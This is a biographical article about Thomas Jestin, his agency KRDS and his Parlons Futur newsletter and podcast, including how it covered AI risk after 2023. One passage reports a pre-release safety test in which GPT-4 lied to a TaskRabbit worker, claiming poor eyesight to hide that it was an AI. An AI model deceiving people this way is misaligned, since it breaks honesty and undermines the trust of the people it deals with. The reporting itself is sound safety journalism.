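# Thomas Jestin: French entrepreneur and founder of Parlons Futur

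## From business school to running an agency in Asia

Thomas Jestin is a French entrepreneur who co-founded the digital marketing agency KRDS in Paris in 2008, moved to Singapore in 2013 and heads the group as chief executive. He also appears in the French-language discussion of AI risk because of Parlons Futur ("Let's talk about the future"), a newsletter and podcast in which he summarises technology and science news. In June 2025, for instance, he devoted an episode to a warning from the three most-cited AI researchers of a "non-negligible existential risk", meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

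### A French Facebook

Jestin took a master's degree in management and entrepreneurship between 2003 and 2006 at what is now Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, according to *Thomas Jestin*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts. There is little record of the next two years apart from one abandoned start-up. In May 2020, Jestin told Renée Kaddouch, who was interviewing people with business in Southeast Asia, that the agency followed directly on "a failed attempt at creating the French Facebook" at the end of business school (Kaddouch, 2020, *Interview of Thomas Jestin, CEO of KRDS*).

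The name and date of that attempt come from an article in an Indian business magazine, SmartCEO's *A truly global social media agency*, which draws on Brice Lecompte, then managing director of KRDS India. In 2007 four young graduates planned a social network called Cancoon. Facebook was plainly about to reach France, and they gave up the idea before launch. (If The Org has the degree right, this was a year after Jestin finished it, so "the end of business school" may be a loose description.)

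The group then built an application called Cursus for their rival, Facebook, which had opened its site to outside developers. Cursus used the school details that users had filled in to help people find primary-school classmates, including those whose names they had forgotten. Each new user had a reason to write to a whole year group, so the application spread by itself. Lecompte said it reached more than 200,000 users in a month. The founders concluded that brands might pay for the same effect, and KRDS opened for business in 2008.

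IMT Starter's *Social media agency & voice applications*, a page from the business school's start-up incubator, names Jestin, Antoine Sandrin and Thomas Guenoux as founders of KRDS. SmartCEO and a magazine profile that KRDS (2017) republished on its site both count four founders, but neither names the fourth. The founders put in their savings, and according to SmartCEO the business soon covered its own costs. Its first client was the television channel Eurosport, for which KRDS made a Facebook application called "List of 23" around the Euro 2008 football tournament. The application drew more than 100,000 users in three weeks without advertising.

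### What KRDS sold

KRDS's early product was the branded application, a small program inside Facebook that carried a company's name and that users passed on to their friends. For brands with a following, the agency also designed pages, wrote and moderated posts, bought advertising on Facebook and reported on the results. Large clients paid an annual retainer, while mobile applications had a fixed price. Some of the work became standard enough to package. Adweek's *KRDS PromoFactory To Offer One-Click Creation Of Facebook Contests, Promotions* describes a tool that let Facebook page managers choose a type of contest, decide which actions counted as an entry (a like, a comment, a message, a post) and set the start and end times. KRDS announced it just after Facebook loosened its rules on promotions.

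That timing shows how much the business depended on Facebook's decisions. According to the 2017 profile, restrictions imposed by Facebook pushed KRDS to change from a pure technology firm into a communication agency. Mobile sites and web campaigns became a larger share of its work. To promote a light-powered watch made by Titan, KRDS built a site that worked only in bright light. When Facebook opened its Messenger service to chatbots in 2016, KRDS set up a separate agency, ohMyBot, to make them. One promoted the Indian film *M.S. Dhoni: The Untold Story* and was, according to the profile, the first chatbot in India's entertainment industry. By 2020 Jestin had also co-founded Yelda, a software company, and was selling voice bots through it.

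For most of its existence, KRDS has advertised its membership of Facebook's partner programme as a credential. Facebook started the programme in December 2009 to direct brands to competent outside developers. *Introducing the Preferred Developer Consultant Program* (Thayer, 2009) listed 14 companies and individuals as members. Three months later, *Expanding the Preferred Developer Consultant Program* (Thayer, 2010) announced 35 more, for a total of nearly 50 in 15 countries. Membership meant that Facebook recommended a firm to clients who were looking for one, but it gave the firm no exclusive territory and involved no investment. *The New Preferred Marketing Developer Program* (Yi, 2012) describes how Facebook merged the programme with a second one for advertising tools in 2012. KRDS later used the title "Facebook Marketing Partner".

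KRDS says on its site that it joined in early 2010, as soon as the programme reached Europe, which fits the March expansion. Its claims to have been first are harder to accept, partly because they vary. The 2017 profile describes KRDS as the first non-American member and the oldest in Asia. The Dubai office's page calls it the oldest partner in Europe and Asia, and a page from about 2022 calls it "one of the first few agencies worldwide". IMT Starter goes further and calls KRDS the first agency to support European brands on Facebook at all. All of these descriptions come from the company or repeat its claims. Thayer's March post does not name the new members, but the programme had consultants in 15 countries by then, so KRDS was probably never the only non-American member. The salest claim is that it was among the first few agencies to join.

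In 2011, AXA Private Equity, then an arm of the French insurer AXA, invested between €2 million and €5 million in KRDS and took a 20 per cent stake, according to *AXA PE invests in KRDS* (Gille, 2011). If the whole sum paid for that stake, the deal valued the agency at €10 million to €25 million. KRDS had completed more than 300 campaigns for over 100 brands, including Coca-Cola and Renault, and was reportedly profitable, though it kept its turnover confidential. Jestin was managing director. SmartCEO, writing two or three years later, gives the stake as 30 per cent. Gille's figure deserves more trust because it comes from a report published at the time of the deal, which names the advisers on both sides.

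The investor later changed its name to Ardian, after AXA sold the majority of its private equity arm to a group that included the arm's managers and staff (AXA, 2013). KRDS's later pages therefore name Ardian as the 2011 investor. It is unclear whether Ardian still holds the shares, and the company's page from about 2022 doesn't mention it.

### India, then Singapore

The AXA money was partly meant for expansion abroad, but KRDS had already begun its move to Asia for a different reason. Jestin told Kaddouch about going to India with a backpack in 2009 to find a way to get technical work done for clients in France. KRDS then opened a studio in Chennai, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and two of Jestin's partners moved there for three years. According to Jestin, the founders only realised afterwards that they could also sell in Asia. The date of the Chennai opening is uncertain. MediaNews4U's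 *KRDS Asia appoints Parth Nagar as Country Manager for KRDS India* (2018) says that Preetham Venkky, later the group's director for Asia, started the Indian operations in 2011, but that may refer to selling to Indian clients rather than to the studio.

Jestin had no contacts in the new markets, so approached leading advertisers cold and showed them what KRDS had done in France. Jestin recalled that these case studies were "eye-openers" in the early years in Singapore. The new markets took time to bring in much revenue. Around 2013 or 2014, Lecompte told SmartCEO that most of the agency's income still came from European campaigns, although that market was stagnating, and that Indian companies were keen on social media but budgeted little for it.

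KRDS expanded to Shanghai partly because it found that the programming interfaces of two Chinese platforms, Sina Weibo and WeChat, resembled the ones it already knew. Facebook and Twitter were of little use for reaching Chinese consumers, and French clients such as Air France wanted help there. KRDS opened in Hong Kong next, in 2015 by its own account, with support from the government's investment agency and three clients already signed, according to Marketing-Interactive's *KRDS launches in Hong Kong*. An office in Dubai served the Gulf, and in February 2018 MediaNews4U listed eight Asian offices, four of them in India.

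KRDS looked for partners in countries where it had no office. In Bizcommunity's *Gorilla to represent SA in SMAK*, the South African agency Gorilla says Jestin contacted it to propose a coalition of independent social media agencies, with one member in each country. A member with a multinational client could ask the others for local research or production. The network cost far less than opening offices, and KRDS was soon telling clients that it could run campaigns "from Japan to Myanmar".

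The sources disagree about when KRDS moved its headquarters to Singapore. The company claims on its current *About Us* page that its global headquarters has been there since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the other sources. Gille called KRDS a Paris-based business in 2011, and Marketing-Interactive still called it Paris-based when the Hong Kong office opened. MediaNews4U placed the headquarters in Singapore by early 2018. Jestin says he has lived in Singapore since 2013, so the head office most likely followed him there some time in the next five years.

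### Advice from 2020

Kaddouch asked Jestin how a company should expand in Southeast Asia. Jestin first said that one of the founders should move there for many years, arguing that the world was entering an "Asian Century" and that a firm had to show its commitment came from the top. Jestin also recommended starting in English-speaking cities and countries, where business is easier and safer, and using the VIE, a French scheme under which companies can post young Europeans abroad. The last suggestion was to put the firm's offering online and find customers through targeted digital advertising. Jestin conceded that this would sound self-serving from the head of a digital agency, but argued that during that spring's Covid-19 lockdowns people had time to try new applications, and advertising was cheap because large companies had cut their spending.

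Jestin's most colourful stories were about hiring. He said that good people were very hard to find and keep. One candidate in Indonesia brought his or her father, who did all the talking, with slides that made a cash register sound at every click. Another, in Singapore, had not read the job description and thought the interview would be a good time to discuss it.

The advice closely follows what KRDS had done. Two founders moved to Chennai and Jestin moved to Singapore, and most of the offices were in places where business runs in English. The exception was Shanghai, which opened before Hong Kong. The advice therefore draws on experience, but it is one founder's account of one agency that survived, and Jestin gave no figures for revenue or profit in Asia.

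Jestin said that KRDS had managed without a lawyer for many years because its contracts with clients were short and followed templates. He was answering a question about the Asian expansion, so this does not necessarily contradict Gille, who names the law firm that acted for KRDS in the 2011 deal. Jestin added that KRDS had "lately" needed a lawyer again for discussions about mergers and acquisitions. He did not say with whom, or whether KRDS was the buyer or the target.

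### Size and present leadership

Jestin described KRDS to Kaddouch as one of the largest independent digital marketing agencies in Asia. No ranking supports that description, and the agency was by then smaller than it had been. The table lists its headcounts over time. Several of KRDS's own pages are undated, so their years are estimates based on other details, such as how long the company says it has been in business. The figure for about 2018 comes from a text by the Middle East office, which gives the whole group's headcount as over 150. The last figure is an estimate by LeadIQ, which sells business contact data.

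| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | 10 | KRDS, looking back |
| September 2011 | more than 50 | Gille |
| About 2015 | 120 | KRDS; Bizcommunity |
| About 2016 | 140 | KRDS |
| February 2017 | around 200 | KRDS, republished profile |
| About 2018 | over 150 | KRDS |
| May 2020 | near 100 | Jestin, to Kaddouch |
| About 2022 | over 90 | KRDS |
| April 2026 | about 172 | LeadIQ, estimate |

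The figure of 200 employees looks too high, since the figures are 140 for the year before and about 150 for the year after. An undated listing by Equinet Academy, a training company, also gives 150. The fall by 2020 seems real because Jestin's own figure and the company's later one agree. Most of it may have been in India, where MediaNews4U reported over 80 employees in four offices in 2018. Two years later, Jestin mentioned only Chennai. Nobody at KRDS has publicly explained the drop, and the pandemic was only a few months old when Jestin spoke. LeadIQ's figure would mean a strong recovery, but it is weak evidence because LeadIQ also lists staff in North America, where KRDS lists no agency.

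The company also claimed that it had "consistently registered a triple-digit annual growth" since its creation. Its staff grew fivefold between early 2010 and September 2011, but then took about four years to double. KRDS has not published the revenue figures needed to check the claim.

Jestin's title had changed from managing director to chief executive by 2018, when MediaNews4U described KRDS as led by Jestin and Venkky. Venkky then left for the Indian advertising group DDB Mudra, and Marketing-Interactive's *KRDS names new managing director for SG market* reported that Jek Han had taken over in Singapore. In his 2021 newsletter *Pas de livre sans sous-vêtement, Musk impose le net aux Taliban*, Jestin still described himself as chief executive and co-founder of KRDS, and said it had offices in six countries. KRDS still lists six agencies, in Singapore, Shanghai, India, Hong Kong, Dubai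 and Paris.

Sunny Johar, who joined as a social media manager in 2017, now manages the agency day to day in Southeast Asia. Marketing-Interactive's *KRDS elevates Sunny Johar to MD of SEA* reported Johar's promotion to managing director for the region, covering Singapore, the Philippines, Malaysia and Thailand. The article is undated, but Johar had been at the agency for eight years when it was written, which suggests about 2025. Johar continued to report to Jestin as group chief executive, which is Jestin's most recent role for which there is good evidence. LeadIQ's entry of April 2026 still lists a "T. J." as co-founder and chief executive.

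## How the newsletter and podcast began and what they cover

Jestin was publishing articles about the future by 2014, while he was running KRDS and some years before the earliest issue of Parlons Futur that can be dated. In a 2020 interview, he told Kaddouch that he was "passionate about Artificial Intelligence and the future of work", but he did not explain his interest further.

Jestin also co-founded Yelda, which sells AI voicebots that answer organisations' phone calls. In a late 2023 issue of the newsletter, *World's largest aircraft; le SpaceX français*, he said that the town hall of Plaisir, near Paris, and the hotel chain Best Western were using the software, and that the Paris start-up campus Station F had picked Yelda for its "Future 40". He discloses this business at the foot of the issue, so readers can consider his commercial interest when the items above it praise chatbots.

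By October 2019 Jestin sat on the board of Live with AI, a think tank that studies how people can live with artificial intelligence and prepare for the changes it brings. In May 2020 he listed a second board seat, at the think tank NXU. His author notes from 2021 to 2023 mention only NXU and describe him as a member, so he may have left the Live with AI board by then. He also co-produces CommitStrip, an online cartoon about the lives of software developers, which by his count drew more than 500,000 visits a month in 2020. The Org lists him as the founder of Kupita, a non-profit that connects mentors with teachers and students in underprivileged areas.

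### Articles in the press

Jestin says he has written more than 50 articles, many of them for Journal du Net, the Huffington Post, L'Express and Les Echos. He gave the same figure in October 2019 and December 2023, so he either wrote few new ones in between or didn't update the count. Some were early guesses about generated media. In November 2015 he wrote for SingularityHub about bringing back the dead digitally, and the title of his September 2017 column in Journal du Net predicted that AI would one day generate an episode of *Game of Thrones* in a second.

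Jestin's 2014 column in Journal du Net, "Quand la démocratie tombera du ciel (grâce à Internet)" ("When democracy falls from the sky, thanks to the internet"), was about beaming an uncensored internet into countries that refuse it. He returned to the subject in his 2021 issue *Pas de livre sans sous-vêtement*, after Elon Musk had suggested that the Taliban could do nothing about his Starlink satellites except "shake their fist at the sky". Satellites linked by laser can relay data to a ground station in another country, so the operator doesn't need one in the country it serves. Jestin invited readers to imagine this in China or North Korea. He didn't mention that each user still needs a dish, which a government can look for and confiscate.

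His most developed argument is against sending people to Mars. He made it in L'Express, in a book and on a website, and summarised it in *Robot fait sa gym, la fusée d'Elon*, a newsletter issue from 2019. He argues that Mars may have places at or near the surface where local microbes could live. Astronauts would inevitably bring their own microbes, some of which could survive in the same places. Scientists who later found life there might be unable to tell whether it was Martian, and the contamination would spoil a unique chance to study a planet still largely free of life from Earth. Jestin would rather send people to the Moon or, once nuclear rockets exist, to Titan, Saturn's largest moon. He says L'Express put his article on its front page and that readers shared it more than 1,000 times.

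Jestin is also interested in panspermia, the idea that rocks can carry life from one planet to another. This strengthens his case in one way, because native and imported microbes would be harder to tell apart if life on Earth and Mars has a common origin. But it also weakens his case, since Mars is less pristine than he suggests if rocks have been carrying microbes between the planets for billions of years.

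### When it started

It is unclear when the newsletter began. *Robot fait sa gym* discusses a presentation that Musk gave "last Saturday" on SpaceX's Starship rocket, which dates the issue to the days after 28 September 2019, and it reads like part of a running series. The podcast dates back to at least 12 November 2018, when the French economist and writer Jacques Attali was interviewed, according to the Parlons Futur podcast page. Older issues of the newsletter may exist, so the podcast did not necessarily come first.

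The podcast shares the newsletter's name and carries interviews, book summaries and spoken versions of newsletter items. Most episodes are in French, though Jestin has interviewed several guests in English. The podcast is listed as weekly, but its episode numbers had reached only 61 by July 2025, an average of less than one a month since the Attali interview. Episodes vary widely in length. One from June 2025 lasts 71 minutes, and one from July lasts nine.

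### What an issue contains

In 2019 Jestin promised a newsletter issue every week, adding "well, that's the goal". An undated issue, *Immeubles en bois, designer babies, semaine de 4 jours*, gives the schedule as "every week (or nearly)", and since 2021 he has promised at most one issue a week. The subjects were at first technology, science and economics. By late 2022, when *Gigantic floating city design* came out, he had added geopolitics and defence to the newsletter's description.

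From 2021 to 2023, Jestin organized each issue of the newsletter like a meal. "L'apéro" offered items of a few lines, often with a link to a video. "À table !" had longer summaries in bullet points, "L'addition ?" (the bill) asked readers to share the email, and a last part introduced "le cuistot" (the cook). Jestin draws on English and French sources, leaves much of the English untranslated, and writes his own remarks in French. In late 2023 he asked readers whether they would be more likely to share the newsletter if it were entirely in French. He was also offering an all-English version, which is probably the "Future Weekly" he edits, according to The Org.

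One of the longer summaries from 2019 shows how Jestin works. He quotes nearly all of it, in English, from a news report about an OpenAI experiment. Two teams of software agents played hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times, with rewards for hiding or finding and no other instructions. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders locked the ramps in place. At around 380 million games, the seekers found that they could climb a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking everything before they built. Jestin adds only a question at the end, asking how long it will be before AI is decisive in planning military or business strategy.

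When he does comment, he is usually enthusiastic but sometimes doubtful. He noted that a lamp powered by seawater or urine gave little light and had no published price. In 2022 he warned readers tempted to use the language model GPT-3 as a search engine that such models could not tell true from false. He was less guarded about SpaceX, which he says fascinates him. *Robot fait sa gym* reported that Starship might carry people into orbit in 2020 and land on Mars without a crew in 2022, but neither happened on time. He did remark that Gwynne Shotwell, the company's second-in-command, was far more serious than Musk about dates.

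In the same issue he argued at length for nuclear power and called it catastrophic that France was giving up research on fourth-generation reactors. He says most French reactors use pressurised water, "hence the risk of explosion, as at Chernobyl", but this comparison is mistaken because the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet graphite design that behaves quite differently.

### Readers and money

Jestin told Kaddouch in May 2020 that more than 5,000 people read the newsletter. He did not say whether he meant subscribers or people who opened the emails, and the later issues cited here give no number.

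Parlons Futur was free until at least the end of 2023. Jestin asked readers only to forward it, or to star it and reply so that email providers would not treat it as spam. By autumn 2025, when he sent out *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1; Why humanoids will fail*, he also offered a paid edition for about the price of a coffee a week, which he said was the minimum that the publishing platform Substack allows. The free email still carried dozens of short items. Eight longer summaries, including one on medieval windmills and another on building in wood, had padlocks beside their titles and were due to go to paying readers the following week.

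### Jacques Attali on AI

Attali, once an adviser to President François Mitterrand, has written many books about the future. Jestin began the 2018 interview by asking him to define artificial and human intelligence, and to say whether a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. According to the episode notes, Attali regarded AI as only a "crude and useful technique of prediction" that would give way to far more promising sciences and technologies. He also called AI a major impoverishment of intellectual thought.

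Attali expected AI to matter most in totalitarian countries, and perhaps to help set up totalitarian systems in democracies. He also said it would be a Chinese technology first. The notes present both claims as teasers that break off at "because", leaving his reasons for the recording. His fear of AI is consistent with calling it crude, since a police state wants to predict what people will do.

Jestin assumed faster progress in his questions than Attali did in his answers. He asked whether jobs based on human contact were really safe, given that AI would soon understand human emotions and simulate them perfectly. He also asked about mass unemployment and about young Americans who were leaving work for cheap digital entertainment. Near the end he brought up the Singularity, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that machine intelligence will outgrow human intelligence and transform civilisation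 within decades. Attali replied that Kurzweil had always seemed to him a nice, naive man "infinitely lacking in culture", but the notes record no argument against the theory itself.

Attali was right that language models learn by prediction, since their basic training is to guess the next word of a text, but "crude" no longer fits what they can do. Jestin's premise about emotions has held up better. In late 2023 he reported a study in which health professionals compared a chatbot's and doctors' answers to medical questions posted on a forum. They rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, against 5 per cent of the doctors'. The study suggests that a chatbot can sound empathetic in writing, which is still far from understanding emotions perfectly.

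### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

On 25 October 2019 Jestin published an episode about a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's cube. The software had learned to turn the cube's faces with a humanlike hand that can move in 24 independent ways, compared with about seven for an ordinary robot arm. Jestin's notes, which he took from his newsletter, begin by listing what was not new. The hand had existed for 15 years. Other robots were much faster, including a machine from MIT that took less than 0.4 seconds. A conventional program written by people worked out which faces to turn and in what order. This last point is a useful correction, because "a robot that taught itself the Rubik's cube" suggests that the robot also worked out the solution.

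OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for getting closer to a goal and penalties for moving away. This takes an enormous number of attempts, which would wear out a real hand, so the researchers trained the program in simulation. By running many copies at once, they gave it thousands of years of practice in a few days.

A simulation never quite matches reality, so a program that learns to handle a virtual cube of one exact weight may drop the real one. OpenAI addressed this with a method called automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulated environment with a cube of fixed size. Once the program performs well enough, the system varies the cube's size, and it widens the range each time the program improves. It does the same with the cube's mass, the friction of the fingers and the look of the surfaces. The researchers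 also changed the direction of gravity. A program that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with the real world, even though nobody has modelled it exactly.

OpenAI also suspected that the program was learning to learn. Because it had a memory and no single technique would work in every environment, it may have picked up a way of adjusting to each new cube. In tests, the hand could still make most moves with some of its fingers tied together or while being prodded with a stuffed giraffe, though it had trained for neither. But it solved the cube only 60 per cent of the time, and only 20 per cent of the time on the hardest scrambles.

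To his credit, Jestin included those failure rates, even though his piece describes the work as revolutionary. He asked whether it was a step towards AI that can generalise, and whether it might help end the "black box" problem, since the researchers could sometimes predict the program's next move from its memory. Almost everything else in the notes is OpenAI's own account, with no outside expert to assess it.

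### Safety nets, China, fuel and Mars

Jestin recorded his conversation with Nicolas Colin in Singapore in March 2019 and published it that September. Colin had co-founded The Family, a firm that backed start-ups, and had written *Hedge*, in which he argued that the social protection built for the industrial age no longer works and needs reinventing. He thought entrepreneurs, rather than the state, would build the replacement, and he rejected a universal basic income. One of his examples was Lambda School, an American coding school that let students pay out of their later salaries. But in 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned the school, by then renamed BloomTech, from consumer lending for misleading its students.

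Jestin has summarized books with opposite views of China. In May 2020 he presented *Has China Won?* by Kishore Mahbubani, formerly Singapore's ambassador to the United Nations, as a remarkable book with a perspective that Europeans and Americans seldom hear. The following January he devoted several episodes to *Disunited Nations*, which he called fascinating. In it, the American analyst Peter Zeihan argues that China is at risk of collapse and cannot dominate the world as the United States did after the Cold War. A few weeks before the Mahbubani episode, Jestin had told Kaddouch that the world was entering an "Asian Century"; he does not say in his notes on Zeihan's book whether it changed his mind.

 

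In December 2023 Jestin published a conversation of more than two and a half hours with Casey Handmer, who had left NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to found Terraform Industries. The notes from Parlons Futur (2023) describe the company's plan to use solar-powered machines to make hydrogen from water, capture carbon dioxide from the air and combine the two into methane, the main component of natural gas. Burning that methane releases only the carbon that the machines took out of the air. The plan depends on solar electricity continuing to get cheaper. If it does, simple machines that waste some power can still be profitable.

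Jestin pressed Handmer about methane leaks, the shortage of sun in winter, and why the company did not stop at hydrogen and sell that. Handmer also argued that building more fission reactors would make no sense, which is far from what Jestin had told his readers in 2019.

At the end, Jestin asked Handmer why we shouldn't send only robots to Mars for now, since they carry much less risk than people of bringing microbes that confuse the search for life. He also questioned whether human bodies can cope with Martian gravity, and suggested testing that first in a spinning space station. A 71-minute episode in June 2025 featured Robert Zubrin, an American engineer who has campaigned for decades to send people to Mars. According to the episode's title, Zubrin thought Musk's plan for getting there would fail and had his own ideas about "how to do it right".

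## What Parlons Futur has said about AI risk since 2023

People who see an existential risk in AI mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They fear that companies will build it before solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Jestin wrote in *Superhuman* that the world was entering a new era. He summarised a CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks. Hinton now thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would try to wipe out humanity. Jestin also summarised an essay by Bill Gates, who expected superintelligence to take between a decade and a century but thought the latest breakthroughs had not brought it much closer.

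The most concrete item described a safety test of GPT-4. Before the model's release, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center gave it a little money and the means to run code, and checked whether it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. It could not, but it did persuade a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not admit this and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Jestin's account, taken from the news site Ars Technica, included both results.

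### Yudkowsky and a television programme

That spring Jestin released a podcast episode called "Une super IA signifie-t-elle la fin de l'humanité ?" ("Does a super-AI mean the end of humanity?"). It summarises the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In *Mouse has 2 biological dads; GPT4 saved this dog*, Jestin calls Yudkowsky the pioneer of alignment research.

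Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, explained the reasoning in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast about their book. He argues that developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it, so it is "grown not crafted" and they cannot be sure what it will end up pursuing. If it is much more capable than people and its goals leave no room for them, they will be unable to stop it, and there will be no second attempt. Soares therefore wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

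Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues for releasing systems early and learning from each one, so that people face as few situations as possible that they must get right the first time. This approach may work if dangerous goals show up in weak systems, where developers can correct them, but it won't work if they show up only once a system is too powerful to correct.

In another episode, Jestin played extracts from the latest edition on AI of *C dans l'air*, a French television discussion programme, and criticised its "approximations and omissions". He later apologised to readers because the extracts were barely audible, and suggested skipping them, since he summarised each one before replying to it. In the newsletter, he did not list the programme's supposed errors.

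### Four reactions to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all the jobs and develop minds that might replace us. Jestin sorted the reactions into four camps, "to simplify".

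He began with those who signed the letter or, in his view, shared its concerns. They worried about short-term harms such as disinformation and about an eventual loss of control. He included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun are known as the "godfathers" of deep learning, and Jestin noted that Bengio was the only one of the three who had not joined a company. He also included Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, though neither had signed. That was a stretch, because both had urged caution, not a pause.

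Other researchers refused to sign because they thought the letter focused on science fiction and neglected harms that AI was already causing. Jestin named Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their concerns included bias, privacy, inequality, environmental damage and cybercrime, and Jestin added some from the New York Times, such as people growing attached to chatbots or mistaking them for humans. He reminded readers that in 2020 Google had stopped Gebru and Mitchell from publishing a paper on the risk of abusive and discriminatory output from language models.

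A more optimistic camp thought that developing AI was the way to solve its problems, that its benefits were already immense and that its risks were still fairly low. Jestin named nobody in this camp, but LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, clearly belongs in it. Elsewhere in the issue, Jestin summarised a radio interview in which LeCun said that a pause made no sense and that more research was the best answer to the problems AI causes. LeCun did not doubt that machines would surpass people at every level, and he thought they would amplify human intelligence. He wanted regulation where lives were plainly at stake, as in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

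Yudkowsky represented the radicals, who would not sign the letter because they thought it played down the danger. Jestin quoted a New York Times remark that Yudkowsky's writings had helped bring about both OpenAI and DeepMind. Many people in the labs shared Yudkowsky's fears and believed this made them the best people to build the technology.

Jestin called OpenAI "fairly ambivalent". The company had written that it might at some point be important to have outside reviews before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Altman said he was "a bit scared" and worried about disinformation and cyberattacks. But he thought the short-term hype was out of control, and expected humanity to create better jobs than the millions AI would destroy. Jestin ended with Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability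 AI, who said the chips needed to train anything bigger than GPT-4 were not yet installed, so nobody would do it for six to nine months even without the letter.

The division into camps was fairly accurate at first, but it soon became less clear. A few weeks later, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Hinton and Altman signed it, according to BetaKit's *A|I*. The statement included no request to stop training AI systems, which made it easier for the head of a lab to sign.

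Jestin did not place himself in any of the camps.

### The argument with LeCun about jobs

He did take a side on employment. In the radio interview, LeCun had said that AI would destroy jobs but create plenty of others, citing YouTubers and influencers. Under the heading "my comment", Jestin asked whether everyone could really become an influencer if AI destroyed a large number of office jobs. He quoted a figure that 47 of the 50 most common jobs in the United States in 2013, which employed about half of all workers, had existed for at least 60 years. He added that when start-ups overturn an industry, they create far fewer jobs than they destroy. He argued that this leads to little unemployment because people move into less productive sectors or into hard, badly paid work around the technology companies, such as warehouse jobs and deliveries.

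The 2013 figure is weaker support than it looks. It shows that most people work in old occupations, but it doesn't show where people go when they lose their jobs. An occupation can also keep its name for 60 years while the work changes completely, and a new technology can create jobs in old occupations as well as new ones.

In the same issue, Jestin summarised an article that explained more precisely when automation eliminates jobs. Automation makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it, and at first companies hire more workers for the tasks that machines can't yet do. Once customers have as much as they want, sales stop growing while productivity keeps rising, so employment falls. This happened in farming, since nobody buys 30 avocados just because they are 30 times cheaper. By this explanation, both men could be right about the same industry at different times.

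The figures from 2026 are inconclusive. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a sceptical look back at the pause letter, cites American unemployment of 4.3 per cent and three months of strong job growth as evidence against predictions that AI will end work. But Jestin had said that unemployment would hardly change, so these figures are consistent with his view as well as LeCun's. Pay is a better test. In spring 2026, Jestin's *Wearable robotic tail; robot fait du ping-pong, du patin à glace* reported a study that found jobs and wages growing in the industries most exposed to AI. That is evidence against a general shift into bad jobs, but it doesn't show what happened to the people Jestin was writing about, who had left those industries.

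Jestin has since reported evidence both for and against the view that AI is disrupting jobs. In autumn 2025 he contrasted a Yale study, which found that AI had not yet seriously disrupted the American job market, with a report in Le Figaro that linked a sharp slowdown in American job creation partly to AI. That December, in *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche ?*, he relayed a claim that existing AI could do the work of more than 20 million Americans, or 11.7 per cent of a workforce of 151 million. He missed that 11.7 per cent of 151 million is less than 18 million.

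### From the OpenAI crisis to "a few thousand days"

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Jestin said the best explanation came from the technology analyst Ben Evans, who described the affair as a coup by people who wanted to slow down and be careful against people who wanted to speed up and be careful. More broadly, Evans argued that nobody knows how great the risk from AI is, because there is no accepted theory of what intelligence is or how close language models are to it, so people rely on analogies and authority. He wrote that Hinton is worried "because he doesn't know, not because he does".

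Jestin also recommended a short film about AI setting off a nuclear war, adding that LeCun would find it ridiculous.

An October 2024 episode covered Altman's forecast that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would put it in early 2030 and four thousand in 2035. Jestin also covered the five levels by which OpenAI measures progress: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act on a user's behalf, "innovators" that help make discoveries, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which fits OpenAI's description of innovators.

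### Three arguments from authority

Jestin (2025), in *IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"*, made the most direct case for taking extinction seriously that has appeared in Parlons Futur. The episode lasts 12 minutes, and the episode notes set out three arguments, all of the kind that Evans had criticised:

- The three most-cited AI researchers, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, are openly concerned, and one of them puts the risk of extinction above 50 per cent.
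- The heads of the four leading AI companies have acknowledged the risk.
- Half of the AI researchers who answered a survey see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

It is unclear from the notes which of the three researchers gave the figure above 50 per cent. The quotations from the company heads also differ more than they appear to in the list. Elon Musk of xAI put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no reason in principle why it couldn't happen. Hassabis said only that the probability was "definitely non-zero". The starkest quotation is from a blog post Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

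Evans's objection has some merit, because knowing how to build neural networks does not make someone an expert in forecasting their effects on civilisation. But if the people who know most about these systems cannot say how dangerous they will become, that is no reason to assume the danger is small. Company heads also usually have an interest in calling their products safe, unless, as some critics suspect, they hope that fear will lead to rules that shut out competitors.

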